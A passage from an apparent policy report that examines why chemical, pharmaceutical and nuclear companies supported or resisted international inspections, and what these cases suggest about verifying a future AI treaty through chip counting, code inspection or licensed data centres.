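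CFC substitutes were forecast to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and only a few large companies had the expertise to produce them. Customers would not switch to something so expensive unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont (1986) said publicly that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialise alternatives, and that with those incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries.

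DuPont gave a different account of its motives. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the company had acted as soon as it saw hard evidence. Critics point out that Heckert had written to senators on 4 March that the science did not yet call for dramatic cuts. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the letter. It is embarrassing for DuPont, but it is also what one would expect if the panel's report changed the company's mind. Maxwell and Briscoe object more persuasively that DuPont had already made the important commercial decision in 1986.

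DuPont and its competitors probably developed the substitutes after they agreed to the treaty, although a more cynical story holds that they already had them. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mention 14 candidate substitutes, and comparing the counts with those for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Patents rose by about 400% after the treaty, or by 135% using a second method. The rise was gradual, whereas companies hiding finished inventions would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as the treaty created a market. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, later dropped the research and revived it only in 1986, so it was probably betting that it could develop them faster than its rivals.

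MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* attributes DuPont's change of position to a mixture of ethics and a wish to influence the rules. That is plausible, though nobody can say how much each motive mattered. DuPont also earned less from the change than it had hoped, because electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, and Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. An AI company that backs a mild treaty to avoid a strict one also risks gaining less than it hopes, because governments can tighten a treaty later.

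The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances like the one between DuPont and the environmentalists "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. A commercial motive does not show that a rule is bad. Whatever DuPont's reasons, CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, by Dugoua's calculation.

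Commercial motives are more worrying when companies try to influence a rule's details. DuPont planned to sell HCFCs, substitutes that still do some damage to the ozone layer, and it argued against early limits on them. Its British competitor ICI had invested more heavily in chlorine-free substitutes and urged the British government to favour an early switch. Falkner links these product plans to a split between American and European negotiators over how quickly to restrict HCFCs. If a cloud company supports licensing data centres under an AI treaty, governments should therefore look closely at who can get a licence and what it would cost a newcomer, since those details are an obvious route to regulatory capture.

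### Who would gain under three designs?

No study has compared how different companies would fare under different kinds of AI verification, so the table below is this report's own analysis, based on the evidence above. Chip counting means declarations and site visits without access to code. Code inspection means inspectors read training code and logs. With licensed data centres, developers may run large AI jobs only in approved facilities. The table assumes all the major AI powers take part and leaves out the effects of the treaty's limits themselves, such as a ban on large training runs.

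Companies that all say they support verification could want incompatible versions of it. Hyperscalers have the most to gain from licences, partly at the expense of the developers who rent from them. Google would have to weigh its interests as a cloud provider against its interests as a model developer.

| Company type | Chip counting | Code inspection | Licensed data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Small gain: some assurance about rivals, little risk to secrets | Could go either way: the strongest assurance, but the greatest risk of leaks | Gain for those that own approved sites; those that rent may pay more |
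| Smaller developers | Little effect if they rent their chips | Loss if the rules cover them, because the fixed costs are heavy | Probable loss through higher rents |
| Hyperscalers | Small loss: they can spread the cost over many chips | Mixed: they could sell secure facilities, but those that train models risk leaks | Largest gain: licences may keep competitors out |
| Neoclouds | Loss: similar fixed costs, much less revenue | Small loss, mostly from disruption to customers | Large loss unless they get licences early |
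| Chip designers | Mixed: sales of trackable chips, but some distrust abroad | Gain if inspectors rely on features that only new chips have | Gain if licences require new chips; loss if they leave fewer buyers |

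## Why did the chemical industry support inspection of its own plants?

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the closest precedent for sending international inspectors into large numbers of private companies. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, but many of the ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, and a chemist can turn it into mustard agent in one step. Satellites cannot detect this, so the treaty relies on inspectors inside commercial plants, as *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains. Earlier arms treaties had barely affected private industry, yet the leading American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), helped to design the inspections and then urged the Senate to accept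 them.

### How companies came round to the treaty

American chemical companies, some of which had made poison gas during the First World War, lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. The companies changed their minds about arms control because public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War convinced them that military work could seriously harm their reputation.

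The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began to support negotiations on a global chemical weapons ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They expected a better treaty if they helped to write it. They also saw that supporting a ban on poison gas would look good and opposing one would look terrible.

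Chemical companies still worried about their secrets. In January 1989 Will Carpenter, a Monsanto executive who led the CMA's work on the treaty, said that companies like his had accepted that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, read those words back to the industry eight years later at a ratification hearing, transcribed in the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The CMA's president, Fred Webber, replied that the negotiators had since dealt with the problem.

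Much of that work followed a conference in Canberra in September 1989. It brought together about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries, including diplomats and representatives of companies that accounted for roughly 95% of the world's chemical production. Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia promised to help governments achieve a ban. They then set up a forum that met regularly in Geneva, where the talks were taking place, and advised negotiators on how inspections of commercial plants should work.

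In June 1991 the associations asked for more inspection, proposing random visits to any plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The draft rules concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. Random visits would have spread the burden across more countries, including those of the associations' competitors, and made it harder to cheat by using an ordinary plant.

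Negotiators expanded the rules, though by less than the associations wanted. The American government at first favoured the proposal, then worried that it would expose sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower scope. The Office of Technology Assessment says American negotiators often cited companies' trade secrets during the talks, although protecting military secrets was a much greater problem. So when a government says it is refusing AI inspections to protect its companies, it is worth checking what those companies have asked for.

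### Trial inspections

By 1993 the countries in the talks had carried out more than 200 trial inspections at their own government and industrial sites. The United States had run seven, two of them simulations. The first U.S. trial took place in February 1989 at a West Virginia plant that made a commercial chemical that can also be converted into nerve agents. The company reported spending 100 staff-hours and $10,000 on it, though industry representatives doubted that a visit by real foreign inspectors would cost so little.

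The second trial, at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore, covered every step from the company's first declaration to a follow-up visit. It also produced a simple way to protect sensitive drawings. The company kept them in a locked container on site, so inspectors could consult them on later visits without taking them away.

The third trial, at a Monsanto plant in Louisiana in September 1990, tested whether an inspector could steal secrets. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant operated and whose only job was to spy. He looked around, read plant records and learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this close to a worst case, because he had two and a half days, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues. But a professional spy would probably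 arrive with detailed knowledge of the plant and a list of questions.

Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about other tests that did not require entering a building. Soil and water from just outside a rocket-propellant factory revealed classified ingredients. At a commercial chemical plant, samples from outside showed what the company was making and some details of how. Companies can cover control panels, but they can do little to stop soil samples from revealing such information. The propellant tests used many techniques that treaty inspectors would not need, but the chemical-plant test used the same type of instrument they would carry.

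### What the companies obtained

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A fourth category covers most other organic chemicals. The table is based on the Office of Technology Assessment's summary.

| Category | Example | Yearly quantity that makes a site liable to inspection | Notice of a routine visit | Longest routine visit |
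|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their final ingredients | Sarin | 100 grams | 24 hours | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2: key ingredients with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: old weapons and ingredients that industry uses heavily | Phosgene | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Most of the industry's products | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

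These thresholds kept most small users out. A company that only bought a Schedule 3 chemical had nothing to declare, and governments also exempted explosives, oil refining, plastics and brewing. In 1993 the American government expected the treaty to affect more than 11,200 facilities, but by 1997 it had lowered its estimate to about 2,000, which officials attributed to the thresholds and exemptions. Helms was suspicious of the falling numbers and pointed out that the government had no new information about 5,583 of the facilities. More than 90% of the remaining 2,000 belonged to the last category in the table and had to file only a three-page form with a few boxes to tick.

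For plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, the treaty also requires a site-specific facility agreement that sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read and where they may take samples. The government negotiates it with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the plant's owner takes part. A company with a secret catalyst, for instance, might offer samples of what enters and leaves the reactor, but not of the mixture inside.

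Companies relied on managed access for challenge inspections, which meant that plant officials had to provide only the minimum information needed to show compliance. Inspectors had to leave within 84 hours unless the host agreed to an extension. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council could block a frivolous request, but only within 12 hours. Bailey doubted that this power would help, because the accuser did not have to supply evidence and could withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors landed.

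An annex on confidentiality governs what happens to the information afterwards. The OPCW may ask only for what it needs and must restrict access to staff who need it. As far as possible, it handles data in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Governments can also reject individual inspectors in advance. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1996) noted that member states must also treat everything they receive from the OPCW as confidential, so that nobody uses it for commercial advantage.

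The annex is weaker on punishment and compensation. The OPCW has legal immunity. Its director-general can lift the immunity of an inspector accused of theft, but doing so achieves little unless the inspector is in a country willing to prosecute. The company would also have to prove the theft, and the first sign is often a foreign competitor selling a similar product more cheaply.

Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might increase industrial espionage only marginally, because bribing an employee would be easier than corrupting an inspector. In a 1992 survey it cites, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied had suffered attempts to steal their secrets, and six of the incidents had cost a total of $86 million. The sample is tiny, and victims were probably more likely to reply, but the survey suggests that companies were already losing many secrets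 without inspections.

### Trade, cost and reputation

The CMA's most quoted argument for ratification was that American companies would lose business if the United States stayed out. Three years after the treaty took effect, member countries would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. In 1996 the CMA warned that this could cost as much as $600 million a year in exports.

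That figure did not survive the hearing. Helms pointed out that the CMA had since cut its estimate of lost sales to at most $227 million, and Webber conceded that $500 million to $600 million was the value of imports and exports together. The industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year, so even the original claim came to about 1% of exports, and the lower estimate to less than 0.4%. Helms added that one pesticide, Amiton, made up more than half of the lower figure and went largely to countries that had not ratified the treaty, whose purchases would not be affected. Webber promised an analysis, but it was not ready when the committee printed the record. (Senator John Kerry, who supported the treaty, put the threatened business at $600 billion, which was more than the industry's total sales.)

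Webber had a better argument. Germany had announced that it would restrict chemical trade with non-members from the day the treaty took effect, and he feared that other large customers would do the same. He called the $600 million the tip of the iceberg, which was plausible, though nobody had measured how much more trade was at risk. Trade restrictions can explain why the CMA wanted the Senate to hurry in 1997, but not why it had supported a ban since 1978, when there was no treaty.

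Companies also hoped that the treaty would eventually loosen American export controls, which were stricter than those their foreign competitors faced. The Office of Technology Assessment calls this a strong incentive. Carpenter had told senators that an effective treaty could do this, and the CMA had joined a coalition supporting a bill to reduce export controls. Webber denied that the CMA wanted to free the ingredients of chemical weapons from controls. He may have been sincere, but governments should notice when a company supports inspections partly because it expects to sell more of what is inspected.

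Large companies had little reason to object to the cost of inspections. The industry already spent about $4.9 billion a year complying with environmental rules, and one manufacturer had around 1,700 employees who spent most of their time on regulators' demands for data. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial plants each year. Even if each one cost $500,000, the highest figure any witness gave, the total would be $20 million, or about 0.4% of what the industry spent on environmental compliance.

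Reputation and the wish to shape the rules probably mattered most at first, when the treaty offered no clear commercial benefit. The low cost then made support easy to sustain, and the trade restrictions made it urgent. Webber said that the treaty was simply the right thing to do, and he may well have believed it.

### The objections of smaller companies

Opponents argued that the CMA spoke mainly for companies that could afford inspectors. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee a week earlier that big companies' skill at dealing with bureaucracies was a barrier to smaller competitors. The publisher Steve Forbes repeated the point. This is the raising-rivals'-costs argument, and it has some merit, since smaller firms had fewer staff to handle the paperwork. But most of them had to file only the short form, and about a third of the CMA's members had sales below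 $100 million.

Ralph Johnson made a much stronger objection. He was a vice president of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he supported the treaty's aim and that the paperwork was not unduly burdensome. But he worried that an inspector who watched one of his reactors could learn its temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time, which would leave Dixie with no secrets about the product being made.

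Johnson also explained why larger companies might not mind inspection. A producer of a commodity such as ethylene can license the process or read about it in the technical literature, so it competes mainly on the size and location of its plants and the cost of its raw materials. A speciality company makes small batches by methods it has developed itself, and often only those methods keep competitors out. The large producers in the CMA could therefore accept inspection more easily, because they had fewer trade secrets to protect and more lawyers.

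Treaty supporters answered that Dixie would probably never see an inspector. Inspections of its category would not start for at least three years. The United States could then receive at most 20 inspections a year across Schedule 3 and the other organic chemicals, which together covered about 1,900 sites, so Dixie's chance of a visit would be about 1% a year. At Johnson's own estimate of up to $50,000 a visit, its expected cost would be roughly $500 a year. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department added that officials would negotiate an agreement in advance to keep inspectors away from whatever Dixie wanted to hide.

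Other companies sent objections of varying quality. Sterling Chemicals expected to spend $200,000 to $300,000 on preparing for and managing an inspection, and said that almost unlimited access to its process data was unacceptable. Webber was surprised, because another Sterling executive had signed the CMA's letter of support the day before. The refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock predicted costs of $500,000 a year, but admitted in its letter that it did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

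Wayne Spears, who made plastic pipe fittings, said he would postpone a factory expansion because of the uncertainty. Senator Joe Biden replied that Spears would not be inspected at all. Biden was right about routine inspections, but a challenge inspection could go anywhere. He also said that Frank Gaffney, a prominent campaigner against the treaty, had helped to prepare every opposing witness. These witnesses were not a random sample of small businesses, though their worries could still be valid.

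The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed the treaty. Kerry listed associations of drug and biotechnology companies among the treaty's supporters, along with the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented many makers of speciality chemicals. That association might have been expected to share Johnson's fears, so its support suggests that many speciality firms considered the protections adequate, although nobody from the association testified that day to explain why. Kerry also cited the National Federation of Independent Business, which had denied opposing the treaty. Kevin Kearns, who spoke for mid-sized manufacturers, replied that most of the federation's members were businesses such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies, which no inspector would want to visit.

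### What the United States added

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Senators attached 28 conditions, several of which protected companies. One required the government to get a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, if a company refused a challenge inspection. Bailey had warned that other countries would copy any American excuse for turning inspectors away.

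Another condition banned sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Under the treaty, inspectors normally analyse samples on site but can send them elsewhere when the results are unclear. That might happen if a plant had cleaned its equipment thoroughly, or had used the same reactors to make a pesticide that resembles a nerve agent. An American laboratory can still analyse the samples, but a country that suspects the United States of cheating then has to trust that laboratory.

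In October 1998, Congress passed the law that put the treaty into effect. The law exempted companies' confidential information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone, including a foreign competitor, request government records. The CMA had good reason to want this exemption, because a study it commissioned had found that companies were already hiring law firms and consultants to obtain their competitors' regulatory filings. The study also found that an engineer could work out secrets by combining data that looked harmless separately.

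The same law lets a company sue the American government if an international inspector steals its secrets. Once the company has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it. This largely solves the problem of proof, at the taxpayer's expense. The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain.

### Did the concessions weaken verification?

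American companies began filing declarations only in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, because the law and its regulations came late. By the late 2010s the OPCW was carrying out 241 industry inspections a year among the roughly 5,000 sites worldwide that were subject to them.

No OPCW inspector is publicly known to have passed a company's secrets to a competitor. The organisation's best-known breach of confidentiality was a leak of internal documents about its investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria. The record on trade secrets is good but not conclusive, because a company may never find out how a competitor learned its methods. Similarly, as of 1993, no country or plant operator had ever complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency had leaked trade secrets.

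The limit on inspections probably weakened verification more than the confidentiality rules did. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, capped at 20. A country with 100 sites could therefore receive eight. If the OPCW used its full allowance and chose sites at random, each site would have an 8% chance of inspection each year. Countries with more than 340 sites reach the cap, and in a country with 1,900 sites the annual chance falls to about 1%. Over ten years, a plant that cheated would have a 57% chance of being inspected at least once in the country with 100 sites, but only a 10% chance in the country with 1,900.

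Neither the Office of Technology Assessment nor anyone at the hearing said that industry asked for this limit, but companies certainly wanted to keep it. Johnson worried that the OPCW might raise it after a few years. Biden later wrote to him that the American government would strongly oppose any increase, and that the inspectorate was unlikely to make even 20 visits to one country. An industry that has agreed to a certain amount of inspection will usually resist further inspection, and it can do so more easily if its own government sits on the council that would decide.

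Still, governments did much of the weakening of verification. They narrowed the industry's 1991 proposal, and the American president's power to refuse inspections protects national security rather than trade secrets. Facility agreements and managed access seem to have weakened verification relatively little, because inspectors can usually check for banned chemicals without learning a company's best production method. Syria, the best-documented violator since 1997, hid a state weapons programme, which more visits to commercial plants would probably not have exposed.

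### What carries over to AI

The most important difference is that the chemical companies no longer made what the treaty banned. Frontier developers would be in the same position only under a mild agreement, such as a ban on releasing models that help people build weapons. A limit on large training runs would restrict their main business and give them a reason to oppose the treaty, however careful the inspectors were.

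Their secrets are also more like Dixie's than a commodity producer's. Cloud companies are closer to the commodity producers, at least when inspectors only count chips, because their business depends heavily on scale and electricity costs. If the AI industry follows the chemical precedent, a trade association dominated by either group will give negotiators a misleading picture of the other.

Dixie could treat inspection as a remote risk, but a handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so they could expect regular visits to their large data centres. Leaving names out of the records, as the OPCW tries to do, would also protect them less, because readers could soon identify an unnamed American site with 300,000 chips.

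In other respects, the small number of AI companies helps. When the American government invited 2,400 chemical companies to seminars about the treaty in 1993, only 110 attended, and many small firms did not know that the rules covered them. An AI treaty would not have this problem with the largest companies. Governments could also negotiate a detailed facility agreement for every major data centre.

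The negotiators limited chemical inspectors' instruments to checking samples against a fixed library of relevant compounds, so that they would show whether a banned chemical was present and little else. AI researchers have proposed similar tests that return only a verdict. But Bailey's laboratory had found that traces of a sample remained in the instrument even after thorough cleaning, so a company that wanted to be safe would have to buy and keep the exposed parts, at about $15,000 per inspection. Her objection also applies to the AI tests. A data centre could insist on keeping any computer that an inspector had connected to its network, which would cost very little compared with the value of a frontier model.

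Governments could copy the Monsanto trial almost immediately. Current AI pilots mostly test whether a company could deceive the inspectors, but they should also test what an inspector could steal. A developer could give an experienced outside engineer an inspector's access for two or three days, then ask them to list everything they learned that a competitor would want to know. This would replace some of the guesswork about leaks with evidence and show which protections were worth negotiating for.

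The chemical industry had plenty of time for such trials. Fifteen years passed between the CMA's first support for a ban and the signing of the treaty, and another seven before American companies filed their first declarations. AI developers release new models every few months, so negotiators who want the AI industry's help with inspections would need to start trials well before a treaty is agreed.

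## Why did drug makers and nuclear firms push to limit inspection?

American drug companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes a letter urging ratification that the president of their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), wrote while the Senate was considering the treaty. By 2000, however, PhRMA opposed random visits under a similar agreement on biological weapons. West German and Japanese nuclear companies had also tried to limit inspection in the late 1960s. They largely succeeded, and the harm this did became clear only in 1991.

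### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but includes no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1995 member states began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary agreement that would add some checks. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed text into a 218-page compromise.

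Each government would declare the sites that a weapons programme could most easily use, such as vaccine plants and high-containment laboratories. International inspectors would visit a few of these at random each year, and could also visit to clear up a confusing declaration. Members could request challenge inspections, which the negotiators called investigations.

The random visits proposed in the 1998 draft were modest. Dando explains in *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* that at most six inspectors would come for up to 48 hours. They could look around, interview staff and audit records, but could take samples only if the company offered. Dando expected about 80 visits a year to sites outside biodefence programmes, out of 1,600 to 3,200 declared sites worldwide. On those figures, a typical site would have a 2.5% to 5% chance of a visit each year.

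According to testimony in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), PhRMA accepted challenge inspections, the most intrusive kind, provided that member governments first voted to approve each one. It also accepted declarations that contained no confidential business information. But it rejected random visits and offered only voluntary, educational ones. A likely reason is that challenge inspections were improbable (nobody had requested one under the chemical treaty), whereas some companies were certain to receive random visits.

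The disagreement seemed negotiable. In August 2000, company scientists from PhRMA's committee and members of the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted a strong protocol, published a joint article, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). The two groups still disagreed about random visits, which the Federation thought essential and the industry thought not worth the risk to secrets and reputations. But both wanted American law to let site managers, rather than officials, decide what inspectors could see. They also wanted companies to approve any declaration about their own plants and to comment on proposed inspectors.

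### Why biological secrets are harder to protect

Roger Majak, whose part of the Commerce Department had hosted the first ten inspections of American chemical plants, explained the industry's worry to Congress in September 2000. A chemical company's main secret is often a catalyst or a production technique, which it can hide from inspectors fairly easily, and much of the rest is already published. But a biotechnology company's secret may be the organism itself, and anyone who left with a few cells could grow more. Majak therefore considered sampling unacceptable.

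Inspectors at a chemical plant can also compare what goes in with what comes out. Majak said this does not work with microbes, because they grow and reproduce. He added that a biological plant can sterilise its equipment within hours, and that there are no reliable signs of weapons work. False alarms were therefore more likely, and a rumour that a vaccine company was making germ weapons would badly damage its business.

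Drug companies were nevertheless used to inspectors. The Food and Drug Administration and officials from countries that imported their medicines routinely visited their plants. In *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg argues that these visits were far more intrusive than anything in the protocol. She has a point, but passing a drug inspection allows a company to sell its drug, while passing a weapons inspection would only confirm that it was not making weapons, which few of its customers had doubted.

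Trial visits could have shown how much of the fear was justified. Rosenberg counts 12 trials that other countries reported to the negotiators. Half involved more than one country or foreign observers. In all 12, the countries concluded that visits would be useful and that companies could protect their secrets. These results are encouraging. But Rosenberg was campaigning for the protocol, and most of the trials came from American allies that also supported it, so they are less convincing than the Monsanto trial, in which the company told an engineer to steal its secrets.

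The United States contributed no official trial reports. Its Defense Department had tried a visit at a vaccine facility in 1995, and in 1999 Congress called for more trials. Majak's department nearly secured a private site, but the plant changed hands and the new owners were less willing. In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told Congress that the government had held no official trial at a drug company (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). Companies feared that a published trial report would inform their competitors, and this fear prevented a trial that could have tested whether it was justified. A confidential report to the government might have avoided this problem. CSIS, a Washington think tank, later recruited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections, so at least some people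 in the industry were willing to help.

### Did the drug industry defeat the protocol?

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, and the talks collapsed. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) said that the protocol would not catch cheats, would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets, and would threaten export controls. It also said that no change would make the protocol's mechanisms work.

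The industry influenced the American position. Majak had said that the government agreed with PhRMA about challenge inspections and was not proposing random visits. In his statement, Mahley repeated the industry's arguments at some length, warning, for example, that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and that a company that shielded too much from inspectors might attract false accusations.

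Tóth's text had already given drug makers most of what they wanted. Declarations would contain no confidential information, inspectors on ordinary visits could not take samples, and the visited site would control access. Rosenberg says the text exempted most drug plants from declaration. Random visits to the remaining sites were the main thing left for PhRMA to oppose.

Two weeks before the rejection, a congressman asked Mahley whether drug companies should be exempt. Mahley personally thought not, but he said exempting them would probably have little impact. If commercial secrets had been the main obstacle, his government could have demanded an exemption and signed. It did not try to get one, which is strong evidence that it had other reasons for the rejection.

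One reason was doubt that inspectors could detect cheating. Edward Lacey of the State Department testified that a militarily useful quantity of a biological agent weighs pounds rather than tons, and that a cheat could make it in an ordinary building and clean up before inspectors arrived. James Leonard, who had helped negotiate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, replied that cheats would still have to worry that a defector or careless cleaning would expose them. Both were probably right, since inspectors would have missed many violations but made cheating riskier and more expensive.

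Those doubts cannot fully explain the American decision, because officials had held them since before the talks began. In September 2000 the chairman of the congressional subcommittee, Christopher Shays, summed up Mahley's case for the protocol as "it won't do much, but it's better than nothing", and Mahley nodded. Less than a year later, under a new president, the government decided that it would be better to have no protocol. Neither the biology nor PhRMA's public position had changed much. Tóth's text was new, but it was closer to what the United States wanted than many of the earlier proposals.

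Biodefence and export controls probably mattered more than drug makers' secrets. The United States had by far the largest biodefence programme, and an attacker could use a list of the germs it was studying to work out which ones it was not prepared for. Some developing countries wanted to use the protocol to loosen controls on biological equipment, which Mahley called unacceptable. Rosenberg accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's criticism and then using it "as a shield" for their own concerns. Her accusation fits how American negotiators had used trade secrets in the chemical talks.

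Industry's objections still hurt the case for inspections. When a government expects little benefit from inspections, even a small commercial risk can lead it to reject them. Protecting secrets also made the inspections less useful. Rosenberg says that the United States insisted on banning sampling and letting the host control access. Lacey then argued that a cheat could use that control to hide evidence. Anyone designing AI inspections should likewise expect a government to weaken the checks to protect its companies and then reject them as too weak.

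### Why PhRMA treated the two treaties differently

PhRMA supported the chemical treaty even though it could bring inspectors into drug plants, since most medicines are made by chemical processes. A general dislike of foreign inspectors therefore does not explain PhRMA's change of position. The number of visits does not explain it either, because the biological protocol would have required fewer than the chemical treaty.

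Drug makers pushed to limit inspection partly because a strain is much easier to copy than a chemical process. But Rosenberg says European drug companies, which often belonged to the same multinationals, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. Their strains were just as easy to copy. Unless she exaggerates their support, the attitude of a company's own government must matter too, perhaps because companies bargain harder when officials seem to welcome their objections.

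Countries also had much less to lose by rejecting the biological protocol than by rejecting the chemical treaty. A country that stayed out of the chemical treaty would lose trade in some chemicals. Under Tóth's text, a conference some years later would only consider whether to ban exports of biological materials to countries outside the protocol, and American negotiators objected even to that. The United States could also reject the protocol and remain a member of the 1972 convention.

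### How nuclear companies obtained narrower inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to accept inspection of its civil nuclear industry. During negotiations, several industrial countries complained that this would put their companies at a disadvantage. According to von Baeckmann, in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, they feared extra costs and industrial espionage that their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would escape. West Germany and Japan objected most strongly. Both hoped to build large nuclear industries, and neither wanted foreign inspectors in its newest plants.

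Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had previously checked particular plants or shipments. Under the new treaty, they would cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. The standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971, therefore covered every declared civil plant but normally limited inspectors to agreed "strategic points", such as the places where material enters, leaves or is stored. Researchers at West Germany's Karlsruhe nuclear centre had done much to develop this approach.

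Inspectors can account for nuclear material without watching anyone process it or learning how a company makes its fuel. Suppose a fuel plant starts the month with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 190. It should then have 510. If inspectors find 509, one kilogram is missing, and they must decide whether the cause is theft or imprecise measurement.

Accounting for nuclear material by measuring it becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, while the IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb from about eight kilograms.

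The agreement also limited how inspectors could collect and use information. They could ask only for the minimum they needed, and a government could make them read especially sensitive designs on its premises so that it did not have to send copies to the agency. East Germany's version, printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), let the IAEA publish summaries about the country's nuclear material only if the government agreed.

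None of this dealt with the complaint about unfair competition. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civil nuclear plants to the same inspectors, except those important to national security. The offer was meant to persuade other countries that American and British companies would not gain an advantage. It had little to do with catching cheats, since both countries already had nuclear weapons and could make more at military sites. The IAEA inspected only a few of the plants, because it had better uses for its budget. The offer was still good enough politically, and West Germany and Japan ratified the treaty in the mid-1970s.

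### What the narrower inspections missed

This system's weakness was that it relied on governments to declare their nuclear material. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor led people to ask whether inspectors would have noticed in time if Iraq had misused the reactor. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA regularly checked declared material.

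Nuclear companies deserve only part of the blame. Governments also wanted to limit inspectors to protect their sovereignty. The 1971 agreement did allow special inspections beyond the strategic points, but the IAEA had hardly used this power. Still, negotiators had written the routine rules largely to reassure honest companies in countries such as West Germany, and the same rules then applied to Iraq.

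The remedy was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) begins the protocol's history in 1991, so the remedy took about six years. Countries that accept the protocol must declare more, including research and the manufacture of important equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol still allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, and joining it is voluntary.

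### When companies support inspection

The chemical, drug and nuclear cases suggest that four conditions affect how companies respond. This inference rests on only three cases, and the conditions overlap too much to measure their effects separately.

| Condition | Chemical makers | American drug makers | West German and Japanese nuclear firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could inspectors easily learn the main secrets? | Usually not, except at speciality firms | Yes, if they could take samples | Not if they kept to strategic points |
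| Would rivals face inspection too? | Yes, in member countries | Mostly | Not at first; American and British firms did later, on paper |
| Did refusal have a price? | Yes, lost trade | Very little | Yes, difficulty importing nuclear fuel |
| Did industry help early? | Yes, including trials at its plants | Officials consulted it, but held no official trials at its plants | Yes, through research on inspection methods |
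| Outcome | Support | Opposition to random visits | Acceptance of limited inspection |

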